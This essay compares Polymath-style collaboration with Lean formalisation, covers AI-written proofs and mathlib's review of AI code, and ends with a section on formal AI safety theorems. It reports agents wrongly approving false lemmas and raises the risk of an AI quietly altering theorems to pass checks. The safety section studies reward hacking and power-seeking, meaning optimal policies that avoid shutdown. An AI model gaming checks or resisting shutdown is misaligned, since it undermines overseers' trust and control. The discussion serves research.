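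Both methods allow people from outside the field to contribute. Andrew Sutherland, who joined Polymath8 with no expertise in Zhang's techniques, noted that mathematics was not the main field of research for a few contributors. He and Castryck both started with the search for narrow patterns, which needed little knowledge of the rest of the proof. Anyone could propose a pattern, a computer could test whether it was admissible, and a public database recorded the narrowest one for each k. So even in a project that relied on expert reading, some of the newcomers did best on work that a computer could check.

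The reader of a finished result saves the most time. The Polymath paper on the first phase, after the authors shortened it, still has 107 pages. A Lean version of the later bound of 246 could have this statement:

```lean
theorem bounded_gaps : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ p < q ∧ q ≤ p + 246 ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the theorem is that beyond every number N there are two primes at most 246 apart. Someone who knows a little Lean can read the statement in a minute. If a proof replaced the `sorry`, they could know the result was true without reading the 107 pages or the paper on the second phase.

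### Speed and labour

Polymath participants got answers quickly. Polymath8 had about fifty comments a day at its peak. Lean is faster still, since it marks a faulty step while the author is typing. In the thread that Srinivas started, Tao said that the tests for the Equational Theories Project took minutes in October 2024. Lean's feedback is also private, so a user can make mistakes alone and post only the version that works. Several people in Polymath8 found it hard to get used to making mistakes on a permanent public page, and colleagues told Pace Nielsen that they were impressed by his bravery.

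But Lean can check only what is written in Lean, and writing a proof that way takes far longer than writing a blog comment. At one week a page, which is within the range Floris van Doorn gave for textbook proofs, the 107 pages would take one person about two years. That estimate assumes the library already contains every concept needed, and mathlib did not exist in 2013. The project drew on Pierre Deligne's work on an analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis, which someone would have had to formalise first. If each group had waited for a formal proof before passing on an improvement, the bound could not have fallen every day.

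Formalisation is much faster with today's AI systems, but much of what a Polymath group does happens before there is any proof to formalise.

### What expert readers can judge

Maynard posted several ideas in Polymath8 that he had not thought through. He later found some of them rather stupid, but he believed that other ideas had helped, and that posting them early was probably more useful than posting finished versions a few days later. An expert can look at a half-formed idea and say that it might work or that somebody has tried it before. For example, Polymath8 participants soon noticed that earlier authors had worked out the best choice of function in one part of the argument. People in the Equational Theories Project also discussed half-formed ideas this way, on Zulip.

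Experts can also judge whether a broken proof is worth repairing. In 2010 mathematicians used the Polymath wiki to examine Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. They agreed that the errors were unlikely to be fixable. Lean would have rejected the proof at the first gap, but it also rejects a good proof with a missing bracket, so the rejection would not have shown whether the errors could be fixed.

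Mathematicians also cannot use Lean to decide which results matter. Polymath1 is a clear example because everyone already believed the theorem. A formal version of Furstenberg and Katznelson's proof would have confirmed it, but Gowers would still have wanted a combinatorial proof, because it would explain the theorem in a different way.

Many people learned from Polymath8 without contributing to it. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate in Memphis, started a weekly seminar with classmates and a professor to study the background. Zhang's paper had baffled David Roberts, who works in a distant area of mathematics, until Tao and the others explained techniques that specialists use without comment. In *Bounded gaps between primes*, lecture notes for a general mathematical audience, Ben Green (2014) referred readers to the project's first paper for the details and called it long but very well written.

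A Lean proof does not teach people in this way unless somebody also writes an explanation. For this reason, Bolan and colleagues took a computer-found proof of one result in their project, that the law E1689 forces all elements to be equal, and reworked it until people could read it. The new version was not needed to check the result in Lean. A blueprint can serve the same purpose for a whole project, but its readers have to judge it as they would a paper.

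### Who gets the credit

Gowers suggested from the start that the group publish under a pseudonym. The papers appeared as the work of D.H.J. Polymath, named after the density Hales–Jewett theorem, with a link to a web page where participants could list themselves. This avoided arguments about who had done enough to be an author. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have a permanent post, was happy to let D.H.J. Polymath have all the credit for the second phase of Polymath8, but he also considered himself a co-author and wanted to take ownership of his part. He did not know whether the people deciding on his tenure would count it. Maynard advised others at the same stage of their careers to think about this before joining. One journal rejected the pseudonym even for the retrospective and asked for the authors' real names.

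In October 2024 the contributors to the Equational Theories Project discussed how to credit their own paper, in the thread Srinivas had started. Tao was inclined to publish it under the project's name. Mario Carneiro objected that he saw little difference between a collective name and no credit at all. He recalled a talk whose speaker had argued that the Polymath name drew attention to the famous people who led the projects. The web page listing participants was not a reliable record, because the wiki had no permanent home. Tao added that he and many others had been unable to include the Polymath papers in the publication lists that their universities use for internal reviews.

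They settled on real names in alphabetical order, with an appendix describing each person's contribution. Srinivas had warned that anything too far from the usual form would be risky for young researchers. The paper has 34 authors, fewer than contributed to the project. Real names seem fairer than a pseudonym for people who need a job, though somebody still had to decide who belonged on the list. Counting lines of code would undervalue people like Tao, who worked mainly on the blueprint and coordination for PFR.

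Authors are also supposed to take responsibility for what a paper says. Srinivas argued that this stops working in a large project, because no single author can be sure that every contribution is sound. Lean mostly solves this problem for the theorems, because an author can vouch for them without reading the proofs. It does not help with the surrounding text, such as the percentage for small magmas that appears to be wrong in the published paper. Tao had expected some contributors would not want to vouch for the report's accuracy.

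## Proofs and reviews written by AI systems

People can't hold an AI system responsible for a mistake as they can a human author, even a stranger, and they can't tell from its fluent writing whether an argument is right. This makes an AI system the clearest case of an untrusted contributor, whose work people accept only because it passes checks.

In July 2026, a mathematician quoted by skybrian received a 12-page PDF with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found. The mathematician refused to read informal mathematics written by an AI system and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, Anthropic's Claude Fable had written a 1,076-line version. In less than five minutes, the mathematician scanned it for harmful code, compiled it on a laptop and read the statement, which used only concepts from mathlib.

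The kernel checks a Lean proof written by an AI system exactly as it would check one written by a person. If an argument has no Lean version, someone who knows the field has to read it. In February, OpenAI released its model's attempts at ten research problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

But AI systems can write far more than people can review. By September 2026 mathlib had around 3,000 open pull requests, about twice as many as in August 2025, and more than 600 of them were active in the review queue, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The blogger thequantummilkman thinks AI coding tools are partly responsible for the growth, but found no statistics that track it over time.

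### New results with Lean proofs attached

In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that it had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem with its AI system Gauss. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, asked Lean users how to make the technology useful to them. Matthew Ballard's first reaction was that the code contained "some monster proof bodies".

Gauss had formalised a known theorem, but in August 2026 OpenAI published new results together with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that solve long-standing open problems or make substantial progress on them. One improves the known limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves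 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding them would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for Sol. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and afterward the model formalised each argument.

Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry` and takes this to mean that every step is fully verified, but files without `sorry` can still contain extra axioms or misformalisations. Checking the ten theorems for these problems would still take much less work than refereeing the 249-page manuscript.

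### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far longer. Dozens of Claude agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) wrote it between 7 and 17 August 2026. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the attempt, occasionally set their priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

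The agents' first attempts failed because, according to Anthropic's announcement, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built with others. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. This tree is much like a blueprint. Each statement has a card, and agents can work on different cards at the same time. Each card also has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

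The agents also reviewed one another's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them. They caught several false ones, but the reviews were not reliable. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found the counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent discovered that it had approved a second lemma because of an invalid cancellation. It had assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying their values by r gives the same results. This fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 gives 2 and doubling 7 gives 14, which is also 2 o'clock.

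Such mistakes could waste the agents' time but not make the final theorem false, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma. An unsuitable definition within the proof could not weaken the theorem either, because the theorem's statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers.

When the platform marked the theorem as proved, this was not yet a complete check. Prove2Me compiles each card's proof on its own, against the statements of the cards it uses. If one agent proved Lemma A from Lemma B and another proved Lemma B from Lemma A, each proof would be valid, but together they would establish nothing. One of the agents pointed out the need for a recheck in its report to the team that night, and advised against saying that the theorem was formalised until that was done. The team then checked the proof in several ways:

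1. The next morning they recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform.
2. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project, which rules out circular arguments. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also derives mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from theirs.
3. They ran comparator with a reference file that imports only mathlib, and it accepted the proof.
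4. They ran nanoda, with small changes to make it faster, and it accepted every declaration.

Kevin Buzzard, whose own Fermat project has a £1 million grant, checked the work independently. The Next Web reports that he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. He also looked for signs of cheating, because Lean's developers had been fixing soundness bugs that summer. He asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, which defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that the agents were extremely unlikely to have used a hack to complete the proof.

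In a blog post quoted in a discussion that jlebar (2026) started, Buzzard wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" from the Fermat proof, because he was already 99.9 per cent sure that the theorem's known proof was right. He found it much more significant that AI systems can now formalise thousands of pages of literature. A week later, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the Fermat proof had "hardly caused a stir". It argued that people no longer needed to write Lean code themselves, any more than they needed to write Python.

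### Correct code that is hard to keep

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the proof out of mathlib. An AI system's account of its own work may be unreliable, but people can check most of these figures by counting, and they are not flattering:

| | Fermat proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Files over mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines | more than 900 | 2 |
| Settings that change how much computation Lean allows | in about 11,700 files | 5 lines |
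| Written descriptions | removed before publication | required for definitions and major theorems |
| Main results | special cases that this proof needs | as general as possible |

The agents worked on each card in isolation, so they produced a lot of duplicate code. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations that appear elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

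The proof is also fragile. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files, or 19 per cent, needed individual repair. These repairs were needed even though nearly a third of the code by bytes consists of generated instructions that keep each file's environment stable, for example by switching off lemmas that `simp` would otherwise use. Building the project from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

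All this matters to people who want to use the proof's intermediate results, but not to someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. For example, the proof includes a theorem of Ribet only in the form that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, and the project's documentation warns against citing it as the general theorem.

### Telling reviewers about AI

Most of the AI-written code that reaches mathlib comes in much smaller pieces. In September 2025, Rothgang (2025) suggested in *policy proposal* that authors should disclose any use of AI in their pull request descriptions. He argued that humans and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, so he would review a request differently if he knew how its author had written it. As an example of what a reviewer could look for, Thomas Murrills described an AI assistant completing the description of a definition with words that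 read well but change the meaning. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer, added that disclosure would also affect his feedback. Advice on finding a shorter proof, for instance, is less useful to an author who didn't write the original.

Others in the discussion had doubts. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa compared using AI to getting help from a friend, which nobody asks about, and thought reviewers should judge only the quality of the result. Niels Voss warned that if reviewers held AI use against a request, authors would have a reason to lie about it. People also disagreed about what to disclose. Yakov Pechersky used an AI tool for renaming and fixing typos, which he didn't think worth reporting, but he wanted authors to say when AI had written a new definition or the statement of a lemma. Violeta Hernández preferred to require disclosure in every case, because an AI system makes decisions that its user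 may not notice.

By June 2026, the Lean community's contributor guide had a rule close to what Hernández wanted. It asks authors to name the tools they used and explain how they used them. Authors must also be able to vouch for all the code and understand everything an AI system wrote. The guide warns that a pull request its author doesn't understand may have negative value, because it leaves the real work to others. It also asks contributors to consider whether they need AI at all.

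Mathlib also has a label, `LLM-generated` (LLM stands for large language model). On 13 May 2026, mathlib's *Maintainers page* listed a request with this label from a new contributor, about approximating functions by straight-line segments. Its author disclosed that Harmonic's prover Aristotle had produced the first proof and that Claude Code then helped shorten and reorganise it. Another request, about determinants, did not have the label. Its author had used AI to search the literature for a name and to test whether some lemmas were true, but had rewritten all the final code by hand. In these two cases, at least, the label distinguished AI-written code from code whose author had only consulted an AI system.

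The labelled request had attracted 58 comments and spent 43 days in review, and a reviewer had recommended merging it. So AI-written code can get through mathlib's review, though it can take a lot of time and discussion. Voss's worry still seems justified. Buzzard says reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code because most of it is poor, so an author who admits to using AI may have to wait longer than one who hides it. The rule that authors must understand their code is somewhat easier to enforce, because a reviewer can ask questions. But Snir Broshi, who reviews requests, complained in December 2025 that he sometimes strongly suspected he was talking to a language model. He also pointed out that such models help people who don't know English to take part.

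The Prime Number Theorem And project also discussed disclosure of AI use in January 2026, partly for another reason. Tao (2026), in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, wanted a record of which proofs AI systems had written so that people could separate them from human work when training future systems. He expected contributors to forget if disclosure depended on their memory. Andrew Peterson suggested a form that appears whenever someone opens a pull request, and Chris Henson suggested listing the AI system as a co-author of each change. Eric Vergo published the complete log of a session in which Claude Code had written a proof for him.

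Alex Kontorovich raised a harder case. He used Claude almost as often as mathlib's documentation, to find theorem names and remind himself of syntax, and he pasted parts of its answers into his files. He asked whether the result was AI-generated or still his. Nobody in the discussion answered him. The contributors described several good habits but did not agree on a rule.

### AI systems as reviewers

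Human reviewers would have less to do if AI systems could review pull requests as well as write them. Xie and colleagues tested whether they can, using MathlibPR, their collection of versions of real pull requests that had all passed the build. An AI reviewer has to identify which versions are ready to merge. The final version of a merged request counts as ready, while a version that was later revised or never merged counts as not ready.

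The researchers tested general language models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, the specialised Lean proof models Goedel and Kimina, and the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. They were surprised that both the models and the agents struggled to pick out the versions that were ready.

The test may make AI reviewers look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts an acceptable request as not ready if the author revises it to improve it or abandons it for lack of time. Human reviewers would presumably misjudge some of these requests as well. Still, maintainers spend most of their reviewing time deciding whether requests are ready, and the results give them little reason to leave that decision to AI reviewers.

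AI reviewers already comment on mathlib's pull requests. Two programs, `botbaki-review` and GitHub Copilot's reviewer, commented on the labelled request, as did several humans. Copilot's reviewer also commented on the request about determinants. Authors can use such comments to fix problems before a person looks at the code, but Buzzard, a mathlib maintainer, says that mathlib does not accept an AI review in place of a human one.

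### Libraries written by AI systems

One way to protect mathlib's reviewers is to put AI-written mathematics in a separate library. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's "merely true" proposal would do this with as few rules as possible. A program would merge whatever passes CI, and contributors could rewrite or even delete one another's files. The organisers would suspend anyone who took part in edit wars, with longer suspensions for repeat offences. Morrison and Commelin hoped that groups with AI provers would share the library as training data and perhaps as a source of mathematics for people.

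The blogger thequantummilkman, who quotes the proposal in a post, doubts that it would work without human moderators, because people would argue about whether a deletion was justified. AI companies might also prefer to keep their proofs in their own repositories and claim full credit for them. The blogger would like the library to allow `sorry`, so that people could post statements of known theorems for AI systems to prove. To settle disputes about rewriting, the blogger suggests accepting only changes that improve a numerical score based on measures such as length, linter warnings and compile time, but expects that the highest-scoring code would look strange and that people would have to keep adjusting the formula.

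Tau Ceti, named after a nearby star, keeps review but gives most of it to AI systems. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative are developing it with academic and industry partners. By December 2026 Tau Ceti divided the work as follows:

- People decide what to formalise. They write roadmaps, mostly in ordinary language with a little Lean, and other people review every change to them.
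- AI systems write all the mathematics in Lean and open the pull requests. People who notice a problem can report it, but they leave the repair to AI systems.
- AI systems review each request by following written instructions, called rubrics, which people write and update. The rubrics tell them to look for misformalisations and vacuous statements, and also cover matters such as naming, generality and reuse of existing results.
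- People still have to approve changes to the project's infrastructure.

CI runs linters on the code and limits each request to 3,000 added lines and each new file to 1,250, so nobody could submit something like the Fermat proof all at once. Tau Ceti follows mathlib's design decisions and won't send its own material to mathlib, though mathlib's contributors are free to adapt it. Tau Ceti aims to formalise a great deal of standard material well enough for others to build on, but doesn't try to match mathlib in explaining and organising mathematics.

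The MathlibPR results are a reason to doubt AI review, even with detailed rubrics. Tau Ceti's organisers have built prototypes in which humans and AI systems compare pairs of reviews, to find out which models and rubrics work best. They also admit that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but argue that people come to trust a definition as others prove more theorems about it and connect it to the rest of mathematics.

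Mathlib's older definitions earned their reputation through use in later theorems, but this test may work less well when AI systems write those theorems too. A person who can't prove an expected theorem may suspect the definition. An AI system told to produce something Lean accepts could instead change the theorem until it can be proved with that definition, and the AI reviewer could miss the change. The roadmaps can prevent this only for results that people have specified precisely enough in advance.

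Contributors to Tau Ceti pay for the AI systems that write their code, which can keep out people who can't afford them. The organisers say they don't know how to deal with this barrier. They make allowances for students, whose thesis topics an AI system could otherwise finish in a few days. When a student's project conflicts with Tau Ceti, the organisers promise to delete material from the library if necessary.

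### What people still need to read

For a single theorem, it works well to have the few available reviewers read only the statement and definitions and leave the proof to Lean. In the benchmark lean-eval, on Lean's website, people review each problem before adding it, and comparator checks the solutions automatically. The mathematician with the 1,076-line file did much the same thing.

A library needs more reading because people also use its intermediate results. The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems, not counting the helper lemmas in its proof files. Reading only the statements, at five minutes each, would take about 2,460 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Mathlib's reviewers therefore could not review a library of this size even if they skipped the proofs.

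It also has a drawback, because a proof can be a sign that something may be wrong with its statement, as the very short proof for Erdős problem 124 was. A program can measure a proof's length, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether it is too short.

The opposite worry is that unread proofs will produce a library nobody understands or can maintain. One upgrade broke almost a fifth of the Fermat proof's files, which gives this worry some support. But the project got through the upgrade, so it is possible to maintain AI-written code. Doing so probably requires somebody to keep paying for capable AI systems. The agents produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text) to write the proof. The Next Web values these at $300,000 at Anthropic's public prices, though Anthropic's own costs would be different. Nobody yet knows what it costs to keep such a library working for ten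 years.

Explanations that help people understand a proof are harder to produce than checked proofs. Buzzard's grant also requires him to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one. Anthropic agrees that a formal proof should not replace an explanation for humans. But a checked proof can help people write explanations. In the discussion that jlebar started, a commenter linked to a tutorial based on the Fermat proof within a day of its release, and said the tutorial would have been hard to write without the proof's outline.

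Mathlib could use the proof in a similar way. Claude's assessment lists concepts that the agents had to formalise because mathlib lacked them, including modular curves, which are central to the theorem's proof. It suggests that people write their own versions for mathlib, using the agents' files as a worked example. Mathlib would then get code that its contributors understand, but its reviewers would still have just as much to read.

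## Safety theorems that could be checked in Lean

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Most of them run experiments, but some prove theorems, and people could treat those theorems like any others in Lean, reading the statements and leaving the proofs to the kernel. A result has to meet three conditions for this to work:

1. People can state it wholly in mathematical terms. "Advanced AI systems will seek power" fails, since nobody can say in mathematics which systems count as advanced.
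2. Experts can agree on the definitions by reading them. They need to see what each definition covers and whether it is the one the result's author had in mind.
3. Somebody has a proof, or a finite certificate, which is a piece of data that a program can check. For example, two factors of a large number certify that it is not prime.

A result can seem to meet the first condition without doing so. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves a classic theorem about rational choice in Lean and offers it as a foundation for AI safety. Its definition of an AI system with aligned preferences includes a requirement labelled "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". Lean ignores the label because it is a comment, so a person still has to decide which real outcomes are catastrophic. Any theorem about such systems also assumes that they meet the requirement, because it is part of the definition. *Safety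 Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes a similar gap in safety proofs generally, which arises because a Lean proof shows only that the statement in the file is a theorem.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated to judge directly. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has won. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long contract drafted by an AI system. Having experts read every such contract would cost too much, but a person could judge a few disputed sentences.

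Their mathematical model replaces human judgement with an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The oracle may answer at random with fixed probabilities, since human judgements vary. The debate is about the result of a long computation that consults the oracle along the way. In the Lean version the debaters are Alice and Bob, and Vera is the judge:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step of the computation gives a 1.
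2. Bob accepts or rejects her figure.
3. If he accepts, the protocol picks a 0 or a 1 at random with that probability, adds it to the record and goes on to the next step.
4. If he rejects, Vera checks this one step with the help of the oracle, and her verdict ends the debate.

If Bob never objects, the last digit is the answer. Vera checks at most one step, so the number of questions she asks the oracle does not grow with the length of the computation.

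Under the theorem, if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability above one half, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If the right answer is no, an honest Bob has the same advantage over any Alice. The theorem requires that a small change in the oracle's probabilities shift the probability of the computation's final answer by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

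This result meets all three conditions, and a Lean proof has existed since 2023. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version leaves out how much memory the players need and counts only oracle queries as time. It also defines sensitivity a little differently from the paper, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. These differences matter to anyone citing the paper's full theorem.

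Lean can't check whether an oracle is a good model of human judgement. The theorem shows only that honest debaters can win, so someone still has to judge whether training will produce honest debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the systems must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that people could have verified with enough time and care.

The model also leaves out some questions people would want to debate. In *lunatic at large's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lunatic at large imagines asking whether a submarine will be watertight at a depth of one kilometre. A physics simulation becomes more reliable at finer resolutions, but the finest would take ten thousand years, so the debaters have no fixed computation to argue about. The post suggests that each debater name a resolution beyond which every simulation supports that debater's answer, and that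 the judge use the finer of the two. A theorem about this procedure would need a new formal statement, as would a theorem about the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) have since proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

### Programs that read each other's source code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players therefore seem bound to get 1 point each.

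Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra comment in one copy would make the other defect (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). Barasz and colleagues instead consider FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers.

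It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each is waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem settles the question. If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P itself. Let A be the claim that the first FairBot cooperates and B the claim that the second does:

1. By the definition of FairBot, B is true if A is provable, and A is true if B is provable.
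2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, defects in this case because it cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

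The paper assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Otherwise FairBot might find a proof that its opponent will cooperate and then lose when the opponent defects. This assumption could be proved in Lean, because Lean's logic is strong enough to show that Peano's axioms hold for the natural numbers. The paper also lets its programs search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* deals with this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

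Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that confirmed its results, and a Lean proof would spare readers from having to trust that program. The definitions are short and precise, so experts should easily agree on them. They are more likely to disagree about what the theorem means for AI safety, since today's AI systems don't decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs in arithmetic.

### Reward hacking

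Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the system numerical rewards for what it does. The reward is usually a proxy for what people want, and a system can score well on the proxy while doing badly at the real task. In one racing game, a boat circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this problem.

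A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its expected return is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if some change from one policy in the set to another raises the expected return under one function and lowers it under the other. In Lean, with P for the type of policies and J₁ and J₂ for the two expected returns, the definition could be:

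```lean
def Hackable {P : Type} (S : Set P) (J₁ J₂ : P → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ p ∈ S, ∃ q ∈ S, J₁ p < J₁ q ∧ J₂ q < J₂ p
```

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point. One proxy rewards only a clean attic, and the other rewards a clean attic and a clean bedroom. Three policies give these returns:

| Policy | True reward | Attic proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
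|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy is hackable relative to the true reward, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is unhackable on these three policies, because no switch raises one return and lowers the other. The first two policies have the same return under this proxy, which the definition allows.

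This proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy is to clean only the kitchen, and another is to flip a coin and clean the attic on heads and nothing on tails. If the robot switches from the first to the second, its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true return falls from 1 to 0.5.

The paper's main theorem is that a proxy reward is always hackable unless it is perfect or useless. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if every policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in exactly the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any set that contains all the policies sufficiently close to some fully random one.

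The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, on average and with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of each visit count times its reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which the return increases. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small step increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. When the set of policies includes every policy near some starting point, it includes one at the end of that step.

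Lean could check that this conclusion follows for every finite environment. One lemma in the paper relies on invariance of domain, a substantial theorem in topology. A Lean proof could probably avoid this theorem, because the paper also gives a simple formula for recovering a policy from its visit counts.

People would still have to judge whether "hackable" is a good definition of the problem. Skalse and colleagues admit that it is strict, arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that training would never find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would have a low proxy return and a very high true one. The definition also ignores the size of the loss, so a drop of a millionth of a point is enough.

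Researchers have not settled on one definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. It defines hacking as optimising the proxy until the true return falls below a threshold. Experts can read such definitions and agree on what each one covers, so Lean could check theorems about any of them. But a proof can't show which definition is right.

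### Power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove theorems about the worry that intelligent systems will resist shutdown because they can't achieve their goals once switched off. They consider policies that are optimal for some reward function in a finite environment, and ask what behavior is optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose a system maximizes its long-run average reward and can end up in any of three states, "off", A or B, where it then stays for good. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the optimal policy avoids being switched off. A corollary in the paper extends this to any finite environment and any reward function. If the system can reach other states in which it could stay for good, at least half of the ways of reassigning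 the rewards make it optimal to end up somewhere other than "off".

The paper also defines a state's power, roughly as the return an optimal policy can expect from that state on, averaged over many reward functions. It shows that actions that keep more options open tend to lead to states with more power. These theorems require symmetries in the environment, so that one set of options contains a copy of another.

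A Lean proof would leave at least two assumptions for people to judge. First, "most" means most reassignments of the rewards, counted equally, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. The authors note that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. Second, the theorems apply only to optimal policies, and the authors acknowledge that even policies with superhuman performance are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expect the main conclusions to extend to such policies but haven't proved it, so this conjecture fails the third condition.

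### Generalisation bounds

Developers can measure how well a system does on the examples it learned from, but they need to know how it will do on new ones. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between the two. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves a standard bound of this kind in Lean.

The bound depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of functions can fit noise. To calculate it, label each of n examples +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, find the function in the class whose values match these labels best (or match their opposites), and average the strength of the match over all possible labels. If every function's values lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every function in the class is at most

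2R + b√(2 log(1/δ)/n),

where R is the Rademacher complexity.

Sonoda and colleagues also prove in Lean that R is at most 1/√n for functions that give each example a weighted sum of its features, where the feature and weight vectors each have length at most 1. With 10,000 examples, R is at most 0.01, so if b = 1 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.02 + 0.024, or 0.044. If a class can match any labels perfectly, however, R is 1 and the bound is greater than 2, which is uninformative because two averages between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

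The theorem meets all three conditions, and experts have used its definitions for decades. Its most important assumption for safety is that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones and are independent of one another. Lean can't check whether a system will face situations after release that are unlike its training data.

The proof took more than two years of mostly manual work. Mathlib had the basic theory of probability, but the group had to prove McDiarmid's inequality, a key step in the argument, from scratch. Whenever they rearranged an expression inside an average, they had to prove again that the average existed. AI systems became useful for routine steps in mid-2025 but could not reliably write whole proofs.

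A second group soon worked much faster with AI. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for learning theory that people and AI systems wrote together. The paper describes the library as built from scratch, though according to Sonoda and colleagues it began with a small amount of existing Lean code.

### What a complete Lean version needs

| Result | Checked so far | A complete version also needs |
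|---|---|---|
| Debate | main theorem, in Lean | running time and memory |
| Cooperating programs | the authors' own program confirmed the results | provability within arithmetic, Löb's theorem |
| Reward hacking | ordinary proof | policies, visit counts and expected returns |
| Power-seeking | ordinary proof | the same, plus optimal policies and long-run averages |
| Generalisation bounds | general bound and two examples, in Lean | complexity estimates for other classes of functions |

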